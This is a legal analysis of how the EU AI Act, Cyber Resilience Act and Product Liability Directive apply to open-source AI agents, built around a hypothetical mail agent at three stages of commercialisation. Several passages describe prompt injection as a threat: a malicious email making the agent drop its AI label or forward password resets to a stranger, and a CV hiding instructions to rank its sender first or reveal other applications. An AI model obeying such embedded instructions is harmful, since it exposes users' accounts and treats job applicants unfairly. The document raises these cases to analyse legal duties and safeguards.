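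A developer who plans to stop maintaining a tool can prepare its users. The developer of our mail agent could publish a final version with a startup notice that there will be no more fixes, then mark the repository as archived. They should also revoke any publishing tokens, as the Cline case suggests.

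## The EU AI Act: what the open-source exemption covers

The precautions described so far, such as answering security reports or limiting an agent's permissions, were voluntary or came from a store's own rules. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law enforced with fines. It exempts some open-source software, but probably not a free agent that writes to people. Losing the exemption makes little difference to security, because the Act's cybersecurity duty applies only to high-risk systems, and few personal agents are in that class.

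### Agents in the Act's risk classes

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are subject to heavy requirements. They include systems meant for certain uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III. Article 50 requires transparency about systems that interact with people or generate content. The European Commission states in its FAQ that all other systems are subject to no requirements. An estimate made when the Act was proposed put these at 85 percent of AI systems.

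The Act doesn't define agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say lawmakers left them undefined deliberately, because they wanted a definition of AI systems that would survive changes in technology. That definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence their surroundings. Nannini and colleagues say agents meet every part of it. The European Commission also applies the rules for AI systems to agents, though as of April 2026 it called its views on agents "only preliminary".

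A person's duties depend on their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under their own name, for money or free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is private. If a company sells a mail agent and a law firm uses it to answer clients, the company is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

### What Article 2(12) exempts

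Article 2(12) takes an AI system out of the Act's scope if its developer publishes it under a free and open-source licence. The exemption is not available for systems supplied as high-risk or for those covered by Article 5 or Article 50. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces this exemption from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July amendments did not change it.

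Article 5's bans will rarely affect a mail agent, but the amendments extended them to systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can breach this ban unintentionally if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, for example as open source. A hobbyist who adds image generation to an agent could therefore have to build in safeguards against such output, though not against intruders.

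Article 2(12) doesn't mention money. The European Commission's *Recital 103* does, although a recital only explains the law and can't create duties by itself. Under Recital 103, AI components lose the open-source exceptions if the supplier charges for them or makes money from them in other ways. Selling technical support counts, and so does using people's personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises do not count. Putting the code on an open repository is not monetisation in itself, but the recital does not mention donations, so a developer who accepts them can't be certain of their position. (The Cyber Resilience Act has a different test for open-source software.)

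The recital refers to components, which include an AI system's software, models and tools, whereas Article 2(12) refers to whole systems. A seller could therefore argue that the restriction on monetised components does not apply to a complete agent. That result would be odd, because it would treat a paid agent more favourably than a paid component.

### Connectors, skills and private users

Many of the tools in the last two sections probably fall outside the Act because they are not AI systems. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), suppliers of free and open-source components have no duties under Article 50 if the components are not themselves AI systems. A typical MCP server or skill does no inference of its own, since the agent's model does that. A developer whose connector lets strangers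 run commands on its host would therefore probably not breach the Act.

Article 25(4) contains another open-source exception. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical help it needs to comply. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* exempts suppliers who offer "tools, services, processes, or components" to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages these suppliers to document their work but does not require it.

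The exception may not cover a complete agent. The main rule in Article 25(4) lists AI systems among the things a supplier might provide, but the exception leaves them out. A company that built our mail agent into a high-risk product might therefore need a written agreement with the agent's developer, while the author of a free connector would not need one. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists two further exemptions, in Articles 53 and 54. Both are in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so they don't help a developer who rents a model from someone else.

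Under Article 2(10), people who use an agent for purely private purposes have no duties as deployers. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it or does it as part of a business, trade, job or freelance work. Someone who lets an agent arrange dinner with friends is a private user, but a freelance translator who lets it answer clients is a deployer. The exclusion covers only the user's duties, so the provider must still comply with Article 50 even if all its customers are private users.

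### Whether answering Anna's mail ends the exemption

Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* makes exceptions for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and for some systems used in law enforcement.

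The mail agent seems to meet this description. Anna can reply to its answer and get another, and the European Commission counts even one prompt and one reply as an interaction. Its guidelines list "managing correspondence" among the tasks that bring an agent under Article 50(1). Nothing in an ordinary email makes it obvious that software wrote it, and the Commission limits the exception to cases with almost no doubt.

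The developer of a general agent like OpenClaw could object that the agent is intended to carry out its owner's tasks, and that the owner decides whether those include writing to anyone. The Commission anticipated this objection and says that a provider who can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with other people should design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with them. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could read "intended" more narrowly. That would hardly help the developer of our mail agent, because the agent's main purpose is to write to people.

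If an agent only prepares drafts, and the user properly reviews each one and sends it personally, the Commission does not require disclosure to Anna. This does not cover a system that sends automatically, even if the user could intervene. Even the drafting agent probably loses the open-source exemption, because Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Article 50(2) makes an exception for help with standard editing, but writing a whole reply from the words "answer Anna's mail" goes well beyond that.

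### What the developer has to add

The visible label is easy to add. The Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top, and also wants an agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Our developer could have ordinary code insert a line with the user's name before each message is sent. This would be more reliable than prompting the model to write the line, because a malicious email could cause the model to omit it. Users can delete the line from their own copies because the code is open, but the provider's duty concerns the system as supplied.

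Machine-readable marking is harder. The provider must also give recipients of the text a way to check it for the mark. The Commission allows providers to rely on a marking method built into the underlying model, but they must still show that it complies. Users of a self-hosted agent often choose the model, so the developer may not know whether the agent's text is marked. Article 50(2) takes technical feasibility and cost into account, which should help a developer working alone, but it has no general exception for hobbyists.

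Labels have some value for security. Someone who receives a strange request from a friend's address may be more suspicious if the message is labelled as written by an AI agent. But an attacker who sees the label also learns that an agent handles the mailbox, so prompt injection may be worth trying.

### Disclosure without a security duty

Article 15 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the protections cover manipulated training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and breaches of confidentiality. These requirements would be useful for a mail agent, but they apply only if it is high-risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace the Act's security provisions to Article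 15 and to Article 55, which concerns general-purpose models. A company that sells access to a powerful model may therefore have security duties that the developer of an agent built on that model does not.

The developer of a general personal agent thus seems to have no cybersecurity duty under the AI Act, with or without the exemption. If Article 2(12) applies, the developer has no duties under the Act. Otherwise, Article 50 requires the developer to disclose and mark what the agent writes. If a malicious email made the agent forward password resets to a stranger, the developer would still comply with Article 50 as long as the forwarded messages were properly labeled and marked. Storing tokens in unencrypted files or leaving the sandbox off by default, as OpenClaw does, would not breach Article 50 either.

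*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar gap: most of the Act's substantive duties depend on high-risk status, which an agent does not necessarily have, and the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is much more demanding on misuse, but it is written for companies that develop models. The paper concludes that a law designed for conventional AI can be ill-suited to agents.

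Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the existing framework, which they think already covers the risks of agents in principle. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on where it operates, what it does and whose rights it affects, so they advise providers to start by listing every action the agent can take, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. This is a useful warning for anyone who assumes a "personal assistant" can never be high-risk. But they list only transparency duties under the AI Act for research and sales agents, and reserve high-risk status for uses such as recruitment.

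Article 25 of the Act suggests that an agent able to do almost anything is not high-risk merely because its provider hasn't ruled out high-risk uses. It covers cases where someone changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system that "has not been classified as high-risk" and thereby makes it high-risk. That provision would have little use if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start. One could still argue that such an agent is intended for high-risk uses unless its provider excludes them. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a claim that an agent can "run your whole company" might support this reading.

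The European Commission writes that complying with Article 5's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require safeguards in an agent's design. Such safeguards could matter for an agent that pressures its user into buying something. But the bans are a poor basis for a general security duty, because a stolen token or an exposed control panel involves no such manipulation by the agent.

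### The mail agent at stages A, B and C

| Case | Likely provider | Disclosure under Article 50 | Cybersecurity under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free hobby project | The developer, but this is disputable | Yes, if the developer is a provider | No |
| B: free and paid editions | The developer's company | Yes | No |
| C: another company's product | The other company, for its product | Yes | No, unless the product is high-risk |
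| An employer uses the agent to screen applicants | The employer | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |

At stage A, the developer may not be a provider, because a provider has to place a system on the market or put it into service. Under the Act, free software counts as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobbyist who earns nothing can reasonably deny engaging in one. Putting a system into service does not require a commercial activity, but it means supplying the system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for one's own use. If all 3,000 users handle only private mail, none of them is a deployer.

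The argument weakens if one user is that freelance translator, which the developer of a self-hosted tool can't know. A developer who runs the agent on their own mailbox might also be putting it into service for their own use. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the matter. They state that providers of open-source systems must comply with Article 50 and that a provider can work for free, but their examples of providers are companies and other organisations. A cautious hobbyist would add the visible label anyway, since it takes only a few lines of code.

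At stage B, the company is clearly engaged in commercial activity. The paid edition also conflicts with Recital 103, if that recital applies to whole systems. The free edition probably counts as commercial supply too, because it helps attract customers for the paid one. None of this adds a cybersecurity duty. The company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the July amendments softened.

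At stage C, the other company becomes the provider of the product it sells under its own name. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies an existing generative system and offers the result as its own. That company is responsible for the new system, and the original provider remains responsible for the original one. The developer therefore does not have to add labels to the other company's product. The Act also does not require the company to tell the developer about flaws it finds in the shared code, or to pay for fixing them.

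### When a user screens job applicants

Suppose the owner of a small firm has the free mail agent read job applications, rank the candidates and reject the weakest. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen CVs as high-risk under Annex III, point 4(a). Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The firm would then have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and meet the cybersecurity requirement, even though it wrote none of the code.

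Typing a new instruction may not change a system's intended purpose. The firm could argue that it merely used a general assistant for another task. But the developer presented the software as a tool for answering mail, and the firm gave it a different job that affects people's livelihoods. If a new instruction didn't count as a change of purpose, employers could avoid the high-risk rules by using general agents instead of recruitment software.

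Applicants would also have a reason to attack such a system. An applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the agent to rank them first, or try to make the agent reveal the other applications. Nannini and colleagues argue that technical standards for Article 15 will have to address where software enforces an agent's privileges, and they favour controls outside the model. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

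The firm then replaces the original developer as the provider of that particular system. But under the amended Article 25(2), the developer must still cooperate with the firm by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This could be a lot of work for someone who gave the software away. The duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The developer of any general agent therefore has good reason to put such a statement in the instructions, although it does not make the software safer for applicants.

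If the developer had instead advertised the agent for recruitment, the developer would be supplying it as a high-risk system and Article 2(12) would not apply. The high-risk duties would then fall on the developer from the start, provided that the developer counts as a provider.

### Dates after Regulation (EU) 2026/1744

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals, it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed to apply the rules. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

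| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 50 in general, including labels on an agent's mail | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the postponement did not change the general date on which the transparency rules apply. If Article 50 applies, the mail agent's developer therefore has to label the agent's messages now, while an employer who uses the agent to reject applicants has another year before the cybersecurity duty begins.

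### Enforcement against an individual

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises an agent mainly when one company provides both the agent and its underlying model. A hobbyist who builds an agent on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore deal with a national authority. The Slovenian regulator AKOS has published an explanation of Article 50(1) that mentions AI agents.

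Authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Anna could complain that the agent's mail had no label. Identifying the person responsible could be harder, especially if the developer publishes under a pseudonym. A developer who lives outside the EU may still be covered, because the Act also applies to providers elsewhere who supply systems to the EU market, and to some whose systems' output is used there.

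The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or, for a business, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two figures applies, so the stage B company, with a turnover of €200,000, would face at most €6,000. A hobbyist at stage A may not count as a business and would then have less protection, because the only fixed cap would be €15 million. Fines must be proportionate, so one near that figure is unlikely for a missing label.

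The authorities have had enforcement powers for only four months, since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who can impose fines but mentions no case against an individual developer or anyone else. A national authority may have opened an investigation that is not yet public.

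## The Cyber Resilience Act: when a hobby project becomes a product

The AI Act has no security duty for an ordinary personal mail agent, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may. That law (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets security requirements for almost all software that connects to a device or network, with or without AI, so it can cover a simple connector as well as an agent. The requirements apply only if someone supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives a mail agent away has no duties under this law. A company that sells the same code has to make it secure, maintain it for years and report attacks within a day.

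### What counts as commercial supply

The European Commission adopted guidance on this question on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), national authorities are expected to treat it as their reference point.

Charging for software is the clearest case of commercial supply. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, gives two others: using free software to sell other products or services, and requiring users to let the supplier process their personal data for reasons other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

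The rule on personal data probably doesn't apply to the developer of a self-hosted mail agent, who never receives the mail. Read literally, the rule would cover every mail agent, because an agent can't answer mail without processing personal data. But the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) suggests a narrower meaning. Its example is a free fitness tracker whose users have to accept targeted advertising or unrelated analytics. A developer who made users send in statistics about their correspondence would have a weaker argument that the rule doesn't apply.

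Accepting donations is much less likely to bring a project under the Act. According to Orrick, a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the software's costs. Donations count as a price only if users effectively have to pay them to get the software or some of its functions. One of the draft's examples is a project that gives security updates only to donors. A hobbyist who wants to stay outside the law therefore can't reserve security updates for donors.

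Selling optional support separately from a free program doesn't count as commercial supply, but selling a version that includes support does. The March draft makes an exception for individuals, who may bundle support with the software if the price covers only their costs, including reasonable living expenses. A developer could therefore make a modest living from a free AI agent without taking on any duties under the Act.

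### Who is responsible for open-source code

Whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution is responsible for it. People who only contribute code have no duties. In the March draft, the European Commission adds that technical permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible. The 933 developers who contributed to OpenClaw 2.0 therefore took on no duties by doing so.

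According to the regulation's recitals, hosting other people's code on an open repository does not in itself count as commercial supply. GitHub and npm therefore don't become responsible for the agents and connectors they host, and ClawHub probably doesn't either. Some skills may also fall outside the regulation because it defines software as computer code, and a skill can consist entirely of instructions in plain English.

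### A free edition beside a paid one

Many developers give away one edition of a program and sell another that is almost identical. The Commission treats these as separate products. Whoever sells the paid edition is its manufacturer, even if they work alone. A company that also publishes the free edition has the duties of an open-source steward for that edition, while an individual who does so has no duties for it.

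A steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* confirms that an individual cannot be a steward.

| Who publishes | Free edition | Paid edition |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | No duties | Manufacturer |
| A company | Steward | Manufacturer |
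| A non-profit that spends all earnings after costs on its non-profit aims | Steward, if the software is intended for commercial use | Also a steward rather than a manufacturer, according to the March draft |

This gives developers a small reason to stay unincorporated. For a free edition, an individual doesn't have to write a security policy, cooperate with authorities or, eventually, report attacks. Those duties are light, and authorities can't fine a steward for neglecting them. An individual who sells a paid edition has the same heavy duties for it as a company would. Many developers also form companies to protect their savings, which probably matters more to them than avoiding some paperwork.

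The distinction is still hard to justify from a user's point of view. The free edition has the same access to a mailbox whether or not its developer has registered a company. Setting up a small association to handle donations, perhaps to pay for security work, may make a hobbyist a steward.

The law gives developers an incentive not to sell their software, or to sell it through a non-profit. A developer who sells even one paid edition takes on all the duties of a manufacturer, none of which would apply if they raised the same amount through donations.

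The treatment of companies that publish both editions also has a weak legal basis. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which suggests that no manufacturer can be a steward of any product. The French text says "other than *the* manufacturer", so a company could be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but not both for the same product. All the language versions have equal legal force. The Commission's guidance, which it can revise, goes beyond both texts by letting one company have both roles for two editions of the same program.

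### What manufacturers and stewards have to do

A manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks before supplying it and design the product to address them. Orrick stresses that the manufacturer can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the design or remove a function.

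| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk assessment, secure design, technical documents, user instructions and the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules | A documented policy that encourages secure development |
| After release | Regular tests and security fixes for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | A policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well |
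| Other people's code in the product | Check it, report flaws to its maintainers and share fixes | No equivalent duty |
| Reporting attacks | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027, depending on the support it gives |
| Other duties | From 11 December 2027 | From 11 December 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

*Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze, lists the maximum fine for manufacturers that breach the essential security requirements. The European Commission confirms that stewards are exempt from fines.

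The five-year support period will be the hardest requirement for many small sellers. Someone who sells a mail agent for a few months and then loses interest would still have to provide security fixes years later. Padilla found many MCP servers whose developers had disappeared, and the Act would apply only to the developers who had supplied them commercially.

### The reporting clock

Manufacturers have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the product's security. The regulation defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). A severe incident, such as malicious code running on users' machines, can qualify even if nobody has identified a flaw.

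The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability. For a severe incident, it has a month from the full notification.

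The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. The duty to report also covers products that were on the market before September. The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty, so a vague complaint from a user does not start it immediately. Fermigier notes that authorities can't fine micro and small businesses for missing the 24-hour deadline.

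These deadlines concern known attacks, so they don't require anyone to answer a researcher promptly. If the duty had applied in early 2026 and Cline had counted as a manufacturer, ignoring Khan's report of 1 January would not have breached it, because the report described a way to steal Cline's publishing credentials but no actual theft. The unauthorised release of 17 February would almost certainly have counted as a severe incident, which the duty does cover. A manufacturer's duty to handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period is more relevant to the weeks when Khan's report went unanswered, but it doesn't begin until December 2027.

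A company also can't rely on its own definition of a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers reject reports of prompt injection that doesn't cross any of their documented barriers. If a manufacturer did the same and an attacker then used prompt injection to steal customers' mail, an authority could still treat the theft as a severe incident.

### When stewards have to start reporting

ENISA and others have caused some confusion among stewards, who could easily conclude that their reporting duty has begun. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the reporting website as a tool for manufacturers and stewards. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the website has accepted reports under Article 14 (manufacturers) and Article 24 (stewards) since it opened on 11 September.

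The regulation's text suggests that stewards' duties apply from 11 December 2027. Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* reproduces the provision that sets this as the general starting date, with two exceptions. Article 14 applies from 11 September 2026, and Articles 35 to 51 apply from 11 June 2026. Article 14 is addressed to manufacturers, and parts of it extend to stewards only through Article 24(3), which is not covered by either exception. *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, also gives the December 2027 date for stewards.

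From then on, a steward's reporting duty will depend on how it supports the software. Under the March draft, a foundation that only manages a project's brand or collects its donations does not have to report anything. One that runs the project's servers has to report severe incidents, and one that also supplies engineers has to report both those incidents and exploited vulnerabilities.

### The mail agent at stages A, B and C

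At stage A, the developer is an individual who earns nothing from the agent, so the law does not apply. It still would not apply if the developer accepted voluntary donations or a company used the code in its own product. OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* tells people in this position that they "don't have to do anything at all". The 3,000 users therefore have no legal assurance that the agent is secure.

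At stage B, the developer's company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and probably the steward of the free one. Since September it has had to report exploited vulnerabilities contained in the paid edition. If an attacker exploits a flaw against someone using the free edition, and the paid edition contains the same code, the company should report it, because the definition of an exploited vulnerability does not require the attack to have been on a paying customer. Users of the free edition will probably benefit from this duty too, because the company has little reason to fix shared code in only one edition.

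From December 2027, if an update changes the agent's purpose or adds a security risk that the company's original assessment did not cover, the law treats the result as a new product that has to go through the checks again. An ordinary security fix does not count as such a change. The draft gives the example of an application that displays and organises emails and then starts making automatic decisions about them. A mail agent that at first only drafts replies and later sends them would probably be a similar case, unless the company had assessed automatic sending from the start.

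The possible fines are out of proportion to a business this small. The cap is €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For a business with a turnover of €200,000, 2.5 percent is €5,000, so the cap is €15 million. The AI Act instead applies the lower figure to small companies.

At stage C, the company that builds the agent into its own product is the manufacturer of that product. It has to check the free code with appropriate care before using it. The European Union suggests looking at the code's history of security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running further tests. If the company finds a flaw, it has to fix it in its own product, inform the original developer and, where applicable, share the fix.

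This rule could make little-used tools much more secure, because a company with paid security staff would in effect review a hobbyist's code and send back fixes. But the 3,000 users of the free agent would still depend on the hobbyist to publish those fixes. Most small agents and connectors also never end up in a commercial product, so nobody will have a legal reason to check them.

### OpenClaw under four arrangements

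Until July 2026, OpenClaw was Steinberger's own project. He controlled the releases, so he was responsible for the code. But because he gave it away, the Cyber Resilience Act would not have applied to him even if it had been fully in force when researchers found the January flaws and the exposed control panels. A free program is exempt even if it has millions of users.

The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward. It employs engineers, and companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA support the code's development and use it in their own products. As a non-profit, it avoids the duties of a manufacturer if it spends everything it earns after costs on its non-profit aims. From December 2027 it will need a documented security policy, and its existing rules on vulnerability reports are a good start. It will also have to report exploited vulnerabilities, because it supplies engineers. It will not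 have to turn the sandbox on by default, since the security requirements for products don't apply to stewards.

A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw, by contrast, has to assess the risks of every default setting it ships, including an agent that runs commands without approval. Steinberger's argument that tighter limits annoy users would not excuse the company from addressing a risk. If it kept up with OpenClaw's frequent releases, it would also have to check repeatedly whether an update had created a new product.

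If a company instead runs OpenClaw on its own servers and lets customers use it through a browser, it will usually be outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick explains that the Act covers software that users receive and run themselves, and generally not software they use remotely. Another EU law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized or larger companies. A small hosting firm could therefore hold the Gmail tokens of thousands of customers and have no duties under the Act, while a firm that sells the same agent for customers to run themselves has all of those duties even though it holds no tokens. Data protection law still applies to the hosting firm. If that firm also supplies an app that cannot work without its servers, the Act may also cover the software on those servers.

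The same distinction applies between packaged and remote MCP servers. Contractors who install OpenClaw for customers are also usually outside the law. Under the March draft, a service provider who installs free software on a customer's server without substantially changing it is not supplying a product. A contractor who sets up an agent on a client's rented server would therefore not breach this law by leaving its control panel open to the internet.

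### The reporting website's first months

The reporting website opened on time. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA published the site's address and user manual on 10 September, one day before the reporting duty began, but the promised tutorial videos were still missing when it opened. Small companies don't need to register in advance. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that users create an account when they submit their first report, and that the Irish authority accepts reports by email only when ENISA has declared the website offline.

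Fermigier complained in September that manufacturers had to type everything into about twenty text fields and could not attach files or submit reports automatically. This is a nuisance for large companies with many products but should matter less to a small one that may never file a report. More seriously, the website did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The deadlines run from that moment, so companies have to keep their own evidence of it.

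The website also opened without voluntary reporting, which ENISA has postponed without giving a date. The regulation allows anyone to report a vulnerability or attack, including a hobbyist at stage A, and voluntary reporting is the only part of the system meant for people who have no duty to report. ENISA released version 1.3 of the website on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. These early accounts concern the forms rather than the reports, so they don't show whether small companies are complying or whether anyone has used the information to stop an attack.

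### What open-source developers objected to

When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, many open-source developers feared that it would treat them as manufacturers, mainly because the term "commercial activity" was vague. ds9a.nl's *EU CRA* calls the worry justified, because someone who tried hard enough could have argued that giving software away was commercial. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) describes how the company worked with partners to persuade lawmakers to avoid unintended harm to open source.

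They won most of what they asked for. The final law excludes free software that its manufacturer does not monetise, as well as people who only contribute code. Lawmakers also created a steward category, with lighter duties and no fines, so that foundations would not have to meet the same requirements as companies that sell software. The recitals remained unclear on donations, because they count donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity but exempt donations accepted without a profit motive. The July guidance settled this largely in developers' favour.

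Nilsen wrote *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* for the security group of CPAN, a volunteer-run archive of software packages. Nilsen objected that the March draft's flowchart left out projects published by an individual maintainer with no central organisation behind them. Small agent tools are usually published this way. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* likewise reports that most open-source projects have no company or foundation that could be their steward.

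Exempt developers may still receive demands from companies that the law covers. FOSDEM's *Helpful replies for FOSS developers* offers volunteers template answers to manufacturers. In one example, a manufacturer wants a list of everything in the code, and in another, a manufacturer wants a bug fixed immediately. The suggested reply to both is that a non-commercial developer has no obligations under the law. The reply about the bug adds that a manufacturer who develops a fix has to share it for free.

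The law provides for voluntary security certificates for open-source software, which manufacturers, users or public bodies could pay for. A hobbyist's agent could then be properly reviewed at no cost to the hobbyist. No such scheme existed by September 2026. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that certificates developers issue for their own code could upset the law's intended balance. Volunteers might then end up doing security paperwork for the companies that profit from their code.

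## The Product Liability Directive and American law: who pays for the damage

A fine under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate a user who has lost money or files. For that, users have to rely on liability law, which determines when one person must pay for harm to another. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will require companies that sell defective software in the EU to pay for some kinds of harm even if they were careful. It doesn't apply to hobbyists who give their software away, and it probably doesn't cover stolen money. In the United States, users generally have to prove that the developer was careless, and they often can't recover purely financial losses.

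### Liability without fault

Someone who seeks compensation for an accident normally has to prove that the other side was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. If faulty wiring in a kettle burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer pays, however carefully it tested the kettle. EU law has applied this rule to goods since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) resolves this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the user's laptop or the seller's servers. A small firm that hosts OpenClaw for its customers may therefore be liable under the directive, even though the Cyber Resilience Act usually doesn't apply to it.

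The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A security vulnerability can be a defect, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. For example, OpenClaw's security page called giving an agent unrestricted command access "spicy", but a company that sold such an agent could not escape liability just by describing the access that way.

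Several rules make it easier for an injured person to prove a claim. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the seller refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered, which could include the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements once they apply. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The seller can try to rebut each presumption.

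No court has decided whether vulnerability to prompt injection is a defect. A seller could argue that no language model resists every attack, so the public can't expect perfect resistance. A claimant could reply that the public can expect ordinary code to stop a mail agent from forwarding password resets to strangers, whatever the model does. The claimant's argument seems stronger when a safeguard would have been easy to add. The "development risk" defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge of the time. The seller would struggle to use it because programmers have known about prompt injection since 2022. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that most of the countries they examined keep this defence, while Finland's draft omits it.

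Sellers can't avoid liability through their terms of use, and member states can't cap the amount. If an attacker exploits a vulnerability, the attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the seller owes the victim. The victim's own carelessness can reduce that amount, for example if they didn't install an update that would have prevented the attack. A seller can also be liable for failing to supply security updates while it is still able to. Claims generally expire ten years after the product first reached the market.

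### Nine December

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old law continued to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December. The European Union corrected this in May 2026, and the new rules now cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

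Older versions of an agent stay under the old rules. But a substantial modification creates a new product, as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the directive can apply to an old agent from the date of a major update.

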